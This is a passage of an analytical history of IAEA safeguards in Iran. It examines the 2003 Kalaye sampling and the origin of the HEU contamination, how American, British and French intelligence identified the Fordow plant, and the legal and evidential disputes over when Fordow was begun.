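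The IAEA took samples from that storage area at the request of Iran's atomic energy organisation and found traces of UF6, which were consistent with a leak. The agency's experts still considered the leak technically not credible, and in October Iran admitted that the missing gas had gone into centrifuges.

In February 2004 Iran suggested that the room had been contaminated in 1997 and 1998 by leaks from other bottles, which held UF6 made in its own experiments. The IAEA did not find this plausible either, and said it could not take the matter further without new information. The particles were real and seemed to support Iran's story, but the story was false. A sample can show that uranium has been in a room, but inspectors still have to work out how it got there.

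### What Iran admitted

On 12 September, four days before Iran received the Kalaye results, the IAEA's Board had given it until the end of October to remedy its reporting failures and cooperate fully. Rowhani told ElBaradei on 16 October that Iran had decided on full disclosure. In a letter dated 21 October, Aghazadeh acknowledged "a limited number of tests, using small amounts of UF6" at Kalaye in 1999 and 2002. He also acknowledged a laser enrichment programme and the separation of a small quantity of plutonium.

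Iran gave the details in meetings between 27 October and 1 November. It said it had first tested the centrifuges in 1998 with xenon, an inert gas. It had then run several series of tests with the missing 1.9 kilograms of UF6, and the last series had reached an enrichment of 1.2 percent. According to a later IAEA report, the 2002 tests involved up to 19 machines. No detailed technical reports or uranium accounts were available to support Iran's account, although the man who had led the work from 1992 to 2001 gave inspectors his personal notebooks.

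The missing gas contained only about nine grams of uranium-235, compared with the 25 kilograms the IAEA uses as its planning figure for a weapon. The tests mattered because they helped Iran to establish that its centrifuges worked. They also settled whether Iran should have declared the workshop, because the IAEA judged the equipment suitable for pilot-scale isotope separation. This small workshop in Tehran, rather than the much larger halls at Natanz, put Iran in breach of its duty to declare an enrichment facility. In the same report, the IAEA said there was no evidence to date that the undeclared work was related to a weapons programme.

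The October letter, which Iran described as a full picture of its nuclear activities, left out its work on the more advanced P-2 centrifuge. In January 2004, after the IAEA asked, Iran acknowledged that it had drawings of the P-2 and had tested rotors based on them. Iran first said it had left this out because of time pressure, an explanation that the IAEA called "difficult to comprehend".

### What the particles proved

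The August samples proved that surfaces at Kalaye had carried kinds of uranium Iran had not declared, but not that anyone had enriched uranium there. By Iran's account, the tests started with natural uranium and never enriched it above 1.2 percent, so they could not have produced HEU. If that is true, the HEU particles, which caused the most alarm, did not come from the experiments Iran was hiding. Contaminated second-hand parts could have left them there even if nobody had ever used UF6 in the workshop.

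Taken alone, the HEU was compatible with Iran's February denial. By now Iran faced the specialists' findings, a shortage of gas that it could not explain convincingly, the particles, and the Board's deadline. I can't tell from the IAEA's reports which of these mattered most in Tehran.

The HEU did undermine Iran's separate claim that its programme was home-grown. Inspectors had taken samples at the Natanz pilot plant before Iran put any uranium into it, and on 11 June they told Iran that these samples also contained HEU. (The finding leaked to the public on 26 August. RFE/RL (2003) called the uranium weapons-grade, but the IAEA later found that particles from the plant's chemical traps were enriched to about 54 percent.) At a meeting in August, Iran replied that the contamination must have come from imported components. That was hard to reconcile with its claim that the programme owed nothing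 to foreign suppliers, and it dropped that claim at the same meeting.

The sample that most directly contradicted an Iranian denial came from another part of the programme. Between February and July 2003 Iran repeatedly said that it had never made uranium tetrafluoride, a step on the way to UF6, even on a laboratory scale. Waste samples from a Tehran laboratory were then found to contain undeclared depleted uranium tetrafluoride, which has less uranium-235 than natural uranium. On 19 August Iran acknowledged that it had made the compound in laboratory experiments. The uranium came from a stock that Iran had written off in 1998 as lost during processing.

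At Kalaye, a tip led inspectors to seek access to the workshop, and a sample taken there cast doubt on Iran's statement. The tip had to name the place but did not have to be right about what had happened there. Iran's statement had to be specific enough for a sample to contradict it. If Iran had said in February that it had bought used centrifuge parts abroad and that some might be contaminated, inspectors would have learned very little from the same particles. They would have had only the missing gas and the specialists' doubts.

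### Where the HEU came from

Iran had just retracted a whole series of statements, so its contamination story did not have much credibility. It also had real problems, which the IAEA set out in February 2004:

- Parts made in Iran carried mostly LEU, while imported parts carried both LEU and HEU. If the imports were the only source, it was not clear why the two should differ.
- The contamination at Kalaye was of different types from that at Natanz.
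- Uranium enriched to 36 percent came almost entirely from one room at Kalaye, in amounts that suggested more than traces. The imported parts had hardly any. (Certain research reactors outside Iran use material of this enrichment.)

By November the agency had about 300 samples, and Iran's explanation that the uranium had arrived on imported components looked more plausible. The agency had found many particles of uranium enriched to around 54 percent on imported components and on rotors assembled from them. Iran had used the same quality-control equipment on foreign and domestic parts, which could have spread uranium from one to the other. Samples from Kalaye and from the imported parts used in workshops showed enrichments up to about 70 percent but practically no depleted uranium. Enrichment leaves depleted uranium as waste, so its near absence is evidence that Iran did not make the highly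 enriched uranium at those places.

The IAEA concluded that the data "tends, on balance, to support" Iran's account of much of the contamination. It had not ruled out undeclared enrichment in Iran, undeclared imports of uranium, or contaminated equipment from other suppliers. Information from the country that had supplied most of the parts suggested that some of the highly enriched uranium came from elsewhere.

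The best test was to sample similar parts that had never been to Iran. In May 2005 another state sent the IAEA some centrifuge components, and the IAEA reported that by August the results supported a foreign origin for most of the HEU. The report does not name the state, but ElBaradei, in *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*, credited progress on the question to "the active cooperation of Pakistan". Inspectors also sampled a site where, by Iran's account, the suppliers had stored the components before shipping them. They found no nuclear material there, according to an IAEA document enclosed with Annan's *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General*, so this check did not help settle the question.

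In early 2007 the IAEA still listed the source of the LEU and HEU particles as unresolved. That August it agreed a work plan with Iran that left open only one contamination question, about a technical university in Tehran (IAEA). Iran's explanation for the particles was therefore probably right for most of the HEU, though the evidence only ever supported it "on balance". In November the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007) found Iran's answers about its declared centrifuge work consistent with the agency's own findings, but inspectors were still trying to verify that the declarations were complete.

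## Fordow, 2009: how three intelligence services identified the plant

In November 2007, while IAEA inspectors were still trying to verify that Iran had declared everything, Iran was building a second enrichment plant inside a mountain about 20 kilometres north of the city of Qom. American, British and French intelligence services were already watching the mountain, but they did not brief the agency until September 2009, a few days after Iran sent it a short, vague letter. Iran named the plant Fordow, though officials and newspapers at the time mostly called it Qom.

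The broad account of how the services identified the plant is fairly reliable. Satellites showed that Iran was building something, and human sources and intercepted communications indicated what it was. The details are less certain because most of them come from officials who would not give their names. Helene Cooper and Mark Mazzetti of the New York Times interviewed many of these officials that week and warned readers that their sources all wanted the story known because it helped the case against Iran. Their article is reprinted in the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal* (2009), a digest of press reports.

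### A missile battery and two tunnel entrances

The services were already looking for a secret enrichment plant when they found Fordow. Once Natanz was under inspection, Iran could make weapons-grade uranium there only in front of the inspectors or after expelling them, and either would have raised the alarm. An American official explained this to reporters in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), and said "the obvious option" for Iran was another secret plant underground.

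Iran drew attention to the mountain by moving an anti-aircraft battery there, which the CIA noticed in 2006, according to TIME's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure* (2009). Western officials gave a similar account to the Guardian, whose article the Deccan Herald ran as *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site*. They said analysts wondered what the missiles were protecting, and satellite images showed heavy excavation in the mountainside. The analysts began to photograph the mountain more often, but it was still one of several suspect sites.

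The missiles were a weak clue because the mountain stood on a base of the Revolutionary Guard, which also runs Iran's missile programme. The International Reporting Project's *Iranian site prompts U.S. to rethink assessment*, a Washington Post article from October 2009, describes a missile base north of Qom full of tunnels and bunkers for storing rockets, so rocket storage was an ordinary explanation for a guarded tunnel.

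Officials gave different answers when asked how long they had known about the site. Some said they had studied it since at least 2004. Others told Karen DeYoung and Michael Shear of the Washington Post that they had learned about it by early 2007. Defense Secretary Robert Gates said on television that they had been watching it for "at least a couple of years" (Gilmore 2009, *Gates*). All of these could be true, since analysts can know about a military tunnel for years before anyone connects it with uranium.

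Commercial satellites also recorded the site, although nobody outside government knew that it mattered. *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* (Brannan, 2009), published after the announcement, presents images from seven dates. In February 2000 there were no tunnel entrances. By June 2004 there were two, both covered, next to a pile of excavated earth, and little had changed by March 2005 or January 2006. In June 2007 a lot of construction material lay beside the entrances. By January 2009 there was much more excavation, and by 27 September 2009 Iran had covered the new excavation as well as the entrances.

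At Fordow, unlike Natanz, the halls were inside the rock, so nobody could measure them from a picture. A second analysis, Brannan (2009), in *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran May Have Been Re-purposed*, concluded that the tunnel had probably begun as a military one, like many others around the country, and that Iran's atomic energy organisation took it over later. If so, even a perfect analyst looking at the 2004 image could not have recognised a centrifuge plant under construction. (An earlier weapons project had also planned to enrich uranium at the site. Western services apparently learned this only from Iranian files seized in 2018, according to FDD (2019).)

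The Institute for Science and International Security's search for the plant was a small, unintended test of how well satellite images alone can locate such a site. On the day of the announcement, its analysts knew of a centrifuge plant under a mountain near Qom but still had two candidate sites. The Institute's *New Satellite Imagery of Suspected Gas Centrifuge Site Near Qom, Iran* (2009) records that they settled on one two days later, using an image taken on 26 September. They chose correctly, but three governments had just told them what to look for and roughly where.

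Governments had better cameras and could look more often. The Post's sources said that Western satellites and spies had examined every portal and ventilation shaft. These give some idea of where the rooms are, but not of what is in them. After American aircraft bombed Fordow in June 2025, satellite images of the craters again revealed little about the halls below. The BBC's *Damaged or destroyed* (2025) said that informers and intercepted communications would probably be vital in working out the damage.

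### What the exiles said in 2005

The National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI) claims to have exposed this site as well. *Iranian Resistance Unveiled Mullahs' Nuclear Site at Qom in 2005* (2009), an NCRI statement, says that the group's foreign affairs chairman, Mohammad Mohaddessin, described the complex at a press conference in Paris on 20 December 2005. The statement quotes him as placing it "near Qom close to the salt lake", with several tunnels and underground buildings, and says that construction began in 2000. It also says that the group gave the IAEA the details and that the agency ignored them.

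The claim looks weaker in an account published at the time, the National Council of Resistance of Iran's *Iran Hides Nuclear Facilities* (2005). Mohaddessin said that Iran had built underground facilities at 14 or more sites near Tehran, Isfahan and Qom, and that the tunnels held research centres, workshops, nuclear equipment and missile command centres. He described a missile factory south-east of Tehran in the most detail. The account doesn't mention centrifuges or an enrichment plant at Qom.

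The NCRI pointed to tunnels near Qom almost four years before the three governments did, and said they had a nuclear purpose. But it listed Qom among many other areas and did not give the kind of directions that had let outsiders find Natanz. Anyone who had found the right mountain in December 2005 would have seen two covered entrances and a heap of earth. On Brannan's reading of the images, Iran had not yet started building the enrichment plant.

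It would also have been hard to follow up. Iran said the site was a closed military property, and inspectors did not get in.

### Three thousand machines

One American official told TIME that CIA analysts had "considered a number of alternatives" to the idea that the mountain held an enrichment plant. Roland Jacquard, a security consultant in Paris, said that some analysts had warned it might be a decoy, meant to distract the West while Iran worked somewhere else. He said the doubts faded as European and American agencies pooled their intelligence, including material from hacked Iranian computers. Jacquard did not belong to any of the services, so his account is second-hand.

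The most useful fact was the number of centrifuges. According to the International Reporting Project article, intercepted communications showed that Iran planned to install only 3,000, far fewer than the 50,000 or so intended for Natanz. By 2008, according to the same article, the services also knew how much electricity the plant would use, and they may have learned this from intercepts too. All of this comes from current and former officials who spoke anonymously. Leon Panetta, the CIA's director, confirmed in general terms that the agency had gradually built up a clear picture, but he would not tell TIME how it had concluded that the site was nuclear.

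Nobody could have found Fordow by its power consumption. At the rate Habib estimated for a small plant, 3,000 centrifuges would need roughly 600 kilowatts, which a military base with workshops could easily use. Analysts who knew both the planned load and the planned number of centrifuges could still use the estimate to check one against the other.

The services did not know what type of centrifuge Iran would install, which was an important gap. The US government admitted this in *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*, a set of talking points it prepared for the announcement. The type matters because a P-2 enriches uranium about two and a half times as fast as a P-1, according to Crail in *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*.

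Newspapers were less cautious. David Sanger and William Broad of the New York Times, citing administration officials, reported that the plant was meant for P-1s. A month later the Washington Post wrote that Iran had revealed plans for a machine twice as fast as those at Natanz. Iran then told inspectors that it currently planned to install only IR-1s, its version of the P-1, though it could refit the plant for better machines later. The two newspapers can't both have been right about the plan, which is a reason to be careful with precise details in press accounts of Fordow, even those nobody has contradicted.

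### The British agent

The most specific account of who first told Western governments what the tunnels were for is an Israeli report from late 2009, Ben-Yishai's *British agent exposed true purpose of Qom reactor*. It says that American, British and Israeli satellites had recorded the building work for years, but that the West learned its purpose only from an agent of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. The report does not name the agent, but says that information from a second Western service agreed with his.

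The New York Times named him in May 2023 as Alireza Akbari, a former Iranian deputy defence minister whom Iran had hanged for espionage that January. The Irish Times also published the investigation, as *Executed British mole was key to eliminating any doubts* (2023). Officials quoted there said Akbari began passing nuclear secrets to Britain in 2004. His job at the time included persuading foreign ambassadors in Tehran that Iran was not seeking a nuclear weapon.

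In April 2008 a senior British intelligence official flew to Tel Aviv and told the Israelis that Britain had a source with high-level access in Iran. Three Western intelligence and security officials said that Britain shared Akbari's information about Fordow with Israel and other friendly services that year. The newspaper reported that, until then, Western agencies had known from satellite images that Iran was building something in the mountain but thought it was a military storage site.

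Yoni Koren, who was chief of staff to Israel's defence minister in 2008, said on the record that the information about Fordow "shocked us". He also said that British human sources reached places where neither Israel nor the United States had anyone. The National's *UK's spy chief says diplomacy not enough to stop nuclear arms spreading* reported that John Sawers, the head of MI6, called the exposure of the site "an intelligence success" in a public speech in 2010. Sawers didn't mention an agent, and Britain has never acknowledged that Akbari worked for it.

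The timing makes sense, because Iran says that its Passive Defence Organisation, which prepares protected sites for wartime use, allocated the tunnels to the atomic energy organisation in the second half of 2007. A well-connected person on the defence side could have heard about that by April 2008, even though, according to the American talking points, only the most senior people in the atomic energy organisation knew of the plant.

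The identification of Akbari is still open to doubt. Iranian state television broadcast videos in which he described his recruitment by Britain, but in an audio message that BBC Persian obtained, he said the confessions were coerced. His family denies that he was a spy, though it accepts that many of the dates and events in the videos are correct. Two Iranians with links to the Revolutionary Guard said that in 2019, with help from Russian intelligence, Iran learned of his role in the Fordow leak. But Iran had executed a senior former official and had an obvious interest in presenting him as the source of its worst leaks.

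The two accounts also conflict. Ben-Yishai reported in 2009 that Iran admitted to the plant because it had exposed the agent. But Iran held Akbari for only four months in 2008, on suspicion of spying for Britain, and then closed the case. He travelled in and out of the country until 2019, and officials kept asking for his advice. Either the 2009 report was wrong about the exposure, or the agent it described was someone other than Akbari.

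MI6 probably had a human source on Fordow, since two reports published more than thirteen years apart say so and Koren supports the claim by name. It is plausible but less certain that the source was Akbari. If he was a source, he was probably not the only one. In 2009 American officials spoke of several human sources, and one said that the agencies had "excellent access". France's role is the hardest to establish. Officials said that its service had shared and analysed intelligence with the other two from the beginning, but they would not answer when a reporter asked which of the three countries had discovered the site.

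### Why the governments waited

At the briefing in Pittsburgh, a reporter asked why the officials had not told the world earlier if they had known about the plant for several years. Such a plant is harder to get rid of once Iran has built it. One official replied that it would have been "a terrible mistake" to go public too soon, because in the early stages "a facility like this could have multiple uses". They had waited until the construction could only be for centrifuges.

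If the three governments had accused Iran in 2007, Iran could have said that a tunnel on a missile base was for missiles. Any inspectors it let in would have found bare rock and building materials. Iran could then have moved the project to another of its many tunnels, and the intelligence services would have lost the site they were watching and perhaps the informants who had told them about it.

In the spring of 2009, the services saw Iran moving equipment into the mountain. The talking points describe this equipment as the infrastructure that centrifuges require. The U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility* says an "accumulation of evidence" that year gave the services high confidence that Iran intended to enrich uranium there. The Post's sources, however, said the breakthroughs that confirmed this came in 2008. The official in Pittsburgh said there had been information about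 Iran's intent "from the very beginning".

That last claim is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. TIME's sources remembered a debate about alternatives, and the New York Times's sources said in 2023 that the agencies had believed the site was for storage. The official may have been counting from when the agent reported, or simplifying the story. A reasonable reconstruction is that the services were suspicious from about 2006, had been told by 2008 what the plant was for, and could match the equipment to that information in 2009.

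The public mistake about Iraq's weapons made them more careful, because a second one, about neighbouring Iran, would have been very damaging. President Barack Obama said he had held the information back for months because it was important "to make sure the intelligence is right". Gates gave the same reason. The evidence they had by September still did not convince everyone. Chinese officials wanted to study it and hear from the inspectors first, and an American official said the Chinese did not want "to buy a pig in a poke".

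Waiting carried real risks. TIME reported that European governments wanted to expose the plant at once, while the Americans preferred to hold back. Each month brought the plant closer to completion, and by September Iran had installed much of the pipework. The delay was safe only as long as the services could see how far Iran had got. They judged that Iran could not start enriching uranium there before 2010, but if Iran had caught their sources or fed them false information, that estimate might have been wrong without their knowing.

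The delay also harmed the IAEA. Its inspectors kept visiting Natanz and reporting to the Board, unaware of a second plant that three of the Board's most influential members knew about. The longer the governments waited, the more chance Iran had to find out that they knew and disclose the plant first, which it did.

The argument about multiple uses justifies the delay until the spring of 2009, but not after that, when the timing depended on diplomacy. Obama had offered Iran direct talks, and in April he told aides that the site should be raised early in any negotiation. In late July he ordered American, British and French intelligence officials to prepare a joint presentation in time for the UN General Assembly in September, for use if Iran refused to talk or disclosed the plant itself, or if the story leaked. A Western diplomat told the Guardian that if the plant had been made public before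 Iran agreed to a meeting, "we would have been accused of torpedoing the process".

All this was partly a patient effort to get the evidence right, as the officials said, but it was also partly a decision about when the evidence would be most useful. An estimate of how long it takes to identify a hidden plant should therefore count only the time up to the spring of 2009, at the latest.

### Five days in September

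At some point in 2009 Iran learned that its secret plant had been discovered. Cooper and Mazzetti report that the Americans knew by late spring that Iran had found out, while DeYoung and Shear put this in early September, around the time Iran agreed to hold talks in Geneva on 1 October. The officials refused to say how Iran had found out.

On Monday 21 September, Iran wrote to ElBaradei that it had "decided to construct a new pilot fuel enrichment plant", which would enrich uranium to up to 5 percent. It said that the infrastructure was in place, that the plant was under construction, and that further information would follow "in an appropriate and due time". The letter gave so little detail that the American talking points say only that there was "reason to believe" it referred to the site near Qom.

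On Tuesday evening in New York, IAEA officials told two of Obama's advisers about the letter. Five of his closest aides met in a room at the Waldorf-Astoria until the early hours and decided to recommend that the United States release its own account quickly, before Iran's description of the site as a small pilot plant became widely accepted.

Obama agreed on Wednesday morning. That afternoon he told the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, at a previously scheduled meeting, and spoke to the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, and the British prime minister, Gordon Brown.

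European officials wanted Obama to make the accusation on Thursday morning, when he was due to chair the UN Security Council. The White House thought this was too soon, because it had not yet briefed its allies or the IAEA. Obama also did not want to distract from the nuclear weapons resolution he was putting to the Council. During the session his national security adviser, James Jones, took his Russian counterpart out of the room and told him that the Americans were going to make the accusation public.

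Official documents give different days for the three services' briefing of the IAEA in Vienna. The talking points give Wednesday. Obama said on Friday that it had happened "yesterday" (White House, *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility*, 2009), and an official at the background briefing specified Thursday afternoon, Vienna time. Thursday is much more likely, because the Americans heard about Iran's letter on Tuesday evening in New York, when it was already late at night or early on Wednesday in Vienna, and then sent a team across the Atlantic. The talking points may reflect an earlier plan.

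Obama, Sarkozy and Brown made the announcement at the G20 summit in Pittsburgh on Friday 25 September. Obama said that Iran had been building a covert enrichment plant near Qom for several years, and that its "size and configuration" did not fit a peaceful programme. The IAEA wrote to Iran the same day to ask for design information and access. In New York, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said that the plant was legal and that Iran had reported it well ahead of its deadline. Whether he was right depended on which version of Code 3.1 applied.

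The official at the briefing thought Iran wrote the letter because it knew it had been caught, and Sawers later credited intelligence work with forcing the admission. But the government's own talking points say only that fear of exposure "may have" prompted the letter. In the Q&A, the intelligence agencies drafted the answer "We do not know" to the question of why Iran had revealed the plant when it did.

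The circumstances favour the officials' explanation. Iran had been silent about the site for years, then wrote ten days before the Geneva talks without giving a location. A planned disclosure would probably have included more information. However, the only evidence that Iran knew about the leak comes from the officials.

### What the inspectors found

ElBaradei went to Tehran, and on 4 October Iran agreed to let inspectors in. Iran sent preliminary design information on 18 October, and the inspectors examined the plant on 26 and 27 October. The IAEA's report of 16 November says Iran gave them access to every area. The inspectors photographed the pipework and other equipment, took environmental samples, and found that the plant matched the design Iran had submitted.

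Iran was building the plant to hold about 3,000 centrifuges in sixteen cascades. At Natanz, Iran was using cascades of 164 machines. Sixteen of those would hold 2,624, so either the total was rounded up or the new cascades would be larger. The building had no centrifuges in it yet, and Iran said that no nuclear material had entered it.

But Iran had installed the mounting pads for the centrifuges, the pipes that would carry gas to and from the cascades, water pipes, and electrical cables and cabinets. It had also installed cold traps, which freeze uranium hexafluoride out of the gas stream, and chemical traps, which catch what is left. It had not connected any of this equipment. A utilities building outside had transformers and water chillers. Some of the equipment had come from Natanz, where Iran also planned to assemble the centrifuges.

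An empty tunnel can become a rocket store or a command post, but rows of centrifuge pads with cascade piping and cold traps are very hard to explain as anything other than an enrichment plant. The three governments had been waiting for this kind of equipment, though it is less clear that they needed to wait until so much of it was in place.

The inspection also tested the intelligence. Several member states had given the IAEA extensive information about the plant's design, and the agency told Iran that this information was consistent with what the inspectors had verified. The three governments had presented their evidence in September, a month before inspectors saw the halls, and the estimate of 3,000 machines had been public since the day of the announcement. The Institute's 2003 estimate for Natanz was never tested in this way.

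The inspection confirmed the plant's layout and size, but not the accounts of how the intelligence services had learned them, since a correct floor plan could have come from an agent, an intercept or a hacked computer. The inspectors also could not tell from pipes and pads when or why Iran had decided to build the plant, so they asked to see the original engineering drawings and to meet the project manager and the designers.

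## The dispute over Fordow's start date, legal status and purpose

In a letter of 28 October 2009, Iran wrote that it had prepared "contingency centers" for various organisations because it feared air attacks. It said its atomic energy organisation wanted a reserve enrichment plant in case Natanz was bombed, received the Fordow site in the second half of 2007, and began building then. Iran planned to start the plant in 2011.

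On this account, Iran decided to build Fordow a few months after March 2007, when it announced that it was returning to the old version of Code 3.1. The old version lets a state wait to report a plant until 180 days before uranium enters it, while the revised version requires a report as soon as the state decides to build. American officials said that Iran had started the project before the announcement. Documents that Israel took from Iran in 2018 suggest that it started much earlier, around 2002.

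### When the project began

Iranian officials gave different start dates for Fordow. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, told a news conference in late September 2009 that the organisation had taken over a military ammunition dump in 2008. Gareth Porter, a journalist who doubted much of the American account, reported this in Inter Press Service's *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit*. He also noted that the American official who briefed reporters on 25 September claimed to know that construction began before Iran's announcement, but declined three times to say when.

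Satellite images narrow the range of possible start dates but don't settle the question. The IAEA told Iran that commercial images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* (Brannan, 2009) adds an image from 10 June 2006 in which Brannan saw no building activity. If both the IAEA and Brannan are right, work resumed in the second half of 2006. Brannan thought the amount of material around the site in mid-June 2007 meant that building had been going on for at least several weeks, and possibly months. Iran's stated start date, the "second half of 2007", therefore looks too late, though perhaps not by much.

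However, Code 3.1 concerns the decision to build a nuclear facility, which a state can make years before or after it digs the tunnel. Iran described Fordow as already "constructed and prepared" when its atomic energy organisation received it, so Iran could say that any work in 2006 or early 2007 was the military finishing a shelter. Cement beside a tunnel entrance is consistent with that explanation. The governments that briefed the IAEA alleged that design work on the plant itself had started in 2006, which would counter that explanation, but the agency's report gives no evidence for the allegation.

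Iran's one physical argument concerned the size of Fordow's cascades, which were to hold nearly 190 centrifuges each, compared with 164 at Natanz. According to a diplomat cited in *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*, Iranian officials said they had changed the number to fit the space, and that this showed the site was not originally designed for enrichment. The change shows at most that the tunnel came before the final cascade design. Iran could still have dug the tunnel for an earlier version of the plant.

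Porter had a better argument for the other side. In the published main judgments of a November 2007 joint estimate on Iran, the US intelligence agencies wrote that covert enrichment work "probably had not been restarted through at least mid-2007". In Inter Press Service's *NIE Reveals Qom Facility Followed 2007 Bush Threats*, Porter adds that a source familiar with the full text said it contained no evidence of a second enrichment site, although the agencies were watching the mountain. This casts doubt on an official's later claim that "we know" construction began before the end of March 2007.

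But the estimate records what the agencies believed in 2007, and they became highly confident that the site was an enrichment plant only in early 2009. They could have worked out the start date afterwards from old images and new sources. Porter gives good reason to think the Americans did not know the date in 2007, but that does not show that Iran started late.

### The Al Ghadir documents

On 30 April 2018 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, announced that Israeli agents had removed part of an archive on Iran's nuclear work from a warehouse in Tehran. They took about 55,000 pages and 55,000 computer files, which Israeli officials estimated to be a fifth of the archive. The papers mainly cover 1999 to 2003, when, according to the archive, Iran ran a nuclear weapons programme called the Amad Plan.

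Albright, Pabian and Stricker (2019), in *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir*, describe several documents that bear on Fordow:

- A photograph of support buildings, labelled as the Al Ghadir project. They matched it to the Fordow site and dated it to 2004 or earlier.
- A progress table from the first half of 2002. Work on a centrifuge plant was due to start in September 2001 and finish in March 2004, and at the time of the table it stood at zero percent.
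- Tunnel drawings with a hall 250 metres long and 13 metres wide, and traps near the entrances to absorb the blast from bombs.
- A draft agreement that hands the Defence Ministry the atomic energy organisation's task of enriching uranium from 3 percent to over 90 percent. It has no date, and Israeli officials think it comes from 2001.

If these are genuine, Iran dug the tunnel for centrifuges, and its claim that the tunnel was a general-purpose shelter is false. Brannan's 2009 view that the atomic energy organisation had probably picked one military tunnel from among many would also be wrong. In May 2018 the Institute for Science and International Security called the plant's origin in the weapons programme "a fact we have long assessed", which seems inconsistent with what Brannan had written for it.

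Albright and colleagues also say that the archive disproves Iran's 2007 start date, but that depends on what counts as the start. Iran halted most of the Amad Plan in late 2003, the images from 2004 to mid-2006 show little progress, and the archive contains nothing about the site after the halt. The atomic energy organisation may well have begun its own plant there in 2006 or 2007. If so, Iran gave roughly the right date for the second project but concealed the first.

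The documents' origin is a reason for caution. Netanyahu was campaigning against the 2015 nuclear deal when he announced them, and Israeli officials chose what to show outside researchers. Iran says the archive is fake and has called it absurd that it would leave such papers in "some random warehouse in Tehran". Porter, in The Grayzone's *Israel leverages dubious nuclear archives to secure new IAEA demands on Iran* (2020), called the documents' authenticity highly questionable and suggested that the theft may never have happened. Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, attributes to the Israeli government the claim that Fordow was part of the Amad Plan.

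The most useful outside opinion on the archive is *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019), by six Harvard researchers whom Israeli officials briefed in January 2019. They write that they could not authenticate the papers. They saw only a selection, and none of them was a document examiner or read Farsi. They also could not tell whether the archive held anything that would help Iran's case. They still found a "convincing case that the archive is real", because the papers were detailed and fit the public record.

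The match between the tunnel drawings and the satellite view is weaker evidence than it appears, because Fordow's entrances had been on public images for years by 2018 and a forger could have copied them. Forging such a large quantity of material would have been harder. Israel also gave full copies to the IAEA and to the American, British and French governments, which had plenty of their own information to check them against, so a forger would have been taking a large risk. The documents are probably genuine, and the tunnel was probably meant for enrichment from the beginning.

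### Whether Iran had to report the plant

Iran gave up the revised code during a confrontation with the UN Security Council. On 25 March 2007, the day after the Council voted for new sanctions, a government spokesman said on state television that the "illegal resolution" had forced Iran to suspend part of its cooperation with the IAEA, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran defiant as UN imposes further sanctions*. Iran then sent the agency a letter on 29 March.

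Porter puts more weight on military threats. Two American aircraft carriers had begun a large exercise in the Gulf on 27 March, and a conservative Iranian politician, Hamidreza Taraghi, said that the Americans might misuse information about Iran's nuclear sites. The layout of an underground plant would help anyone planning to bomb it, so Iran had a reason for secrecy that did not involve making weapons. But the old code would have been just as useful to a government that wanted a secret weapons plant, and if building had resumed in 2006, Iran may have given up the revised code with Fordow in mind.

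The IAEA never accepted the change. It holds that under Article 39 of the safeguards agreement, neither side can alter the Subsidiary Arrangements, which contain Code 3.1, without the other's agreement. Its legal adviser repeated this in a March 2009 statement (IAEA, 2009). In a piece for the Carnegie Endowment (2009), James Acton argued that Iran obviously broke Code 3.1 if it began Fordow before March 2007, and still broke it if it decided to build the plant later, because the rule had never stopped applying. In November 2009 the IAEA also found that Iran had broken the rule, even on the date Iran gave.

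Porter argued that Iran could withdraw from the arrangements because Article 39 forbids changing them but does not mention withdrawal. He added that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to withdraw from a single provision if it is separable, was not essential to the other party's consent, and can be removed without making the remaining agreement unfair. This argument is weak, because those conditions decide only whether a state that already has a ground for withdrawal can apply it to part of a treaty, and do not supply that ground. Porter also thought the IAEA's legal adviser had apparently accepted that Iran met the conditions, but the adviser had said in the same statement that Iran could not suspend the code by itself.

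Dan Joyner, an international lawyer, raised a broader objection, concluding that subsidiary arrangements may not be legally binding (Arms Control Wonk, *Acton vs Joyner*, 2010). If so, Iran broke no legal duty under Code 3.1, whatever Fordow's start date.

| When Iran decided to build | If the revised code still applied, as the IAEA holds | If Iran validly left it in March 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2002, as the Al Ghadir papers suggest | Late | Late, since Iran accepted the revised code in February 2003 |
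| 2006, the date other governments gave for the design work | Late | Late, since the duty arose before Iran left |
| Second half of 2007, or 2008, as Iran said | Late | On time |

The top row is uncertain. Iran made the Al Ghadir plan before it accepted the revised code, so the row assumes that accepting the code created a duty to report plants already planned. In the bottom row, Iran's letter to the IAEA came at least nine months before the old deadline, which could not have fallen before about July 2010 if the plant started up in 2011.

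The legal adviser also qualified his finding that Iran's conduct was inconsistent with the Subsidiary Arrangements, saying it "should be seen in proper context", in a passage quoted by an opinion column, *IAEA Legal Expert Stifles Neocrazies* (2009). Article 42 of the safeguards agreement, which governs design information, is broadly worded, and the agency had accepted the old code as satisfying it for some 22 years. He therefore found it difficult to conclude that following the old code "in itself constitutes non-compliance with, or a breach of, the Safeguards Agreement". This matters because a finding of non-compliance with the agreement is what sends a state to the Security Council. The IAEA's November report on Fordow kept to the narrower wording about the Subsidiary Arrangements.

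Iran applied the same reading of the code to a power reactor planned at Darkhovin, which it had announced publicly, so it did not invent its legal position just for Fordow. On 22 September 2009, the day after its letter about Fordow, Iran sent the IAEA the Darkhovin design information that the agency had been requesting since December 2007. In both letters Iran said that it was cooperating voluntarily and had no duty to report. The IAEA found Iran late on Darkhovin as well.

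Few governments sided with Iran. On 27 November the IAEA's Board voted 25 to 3, with six abstentions, to call on Iran to stop building Fordow. China and Russia voted with the majority.

### What 3,000 centrifuges could make

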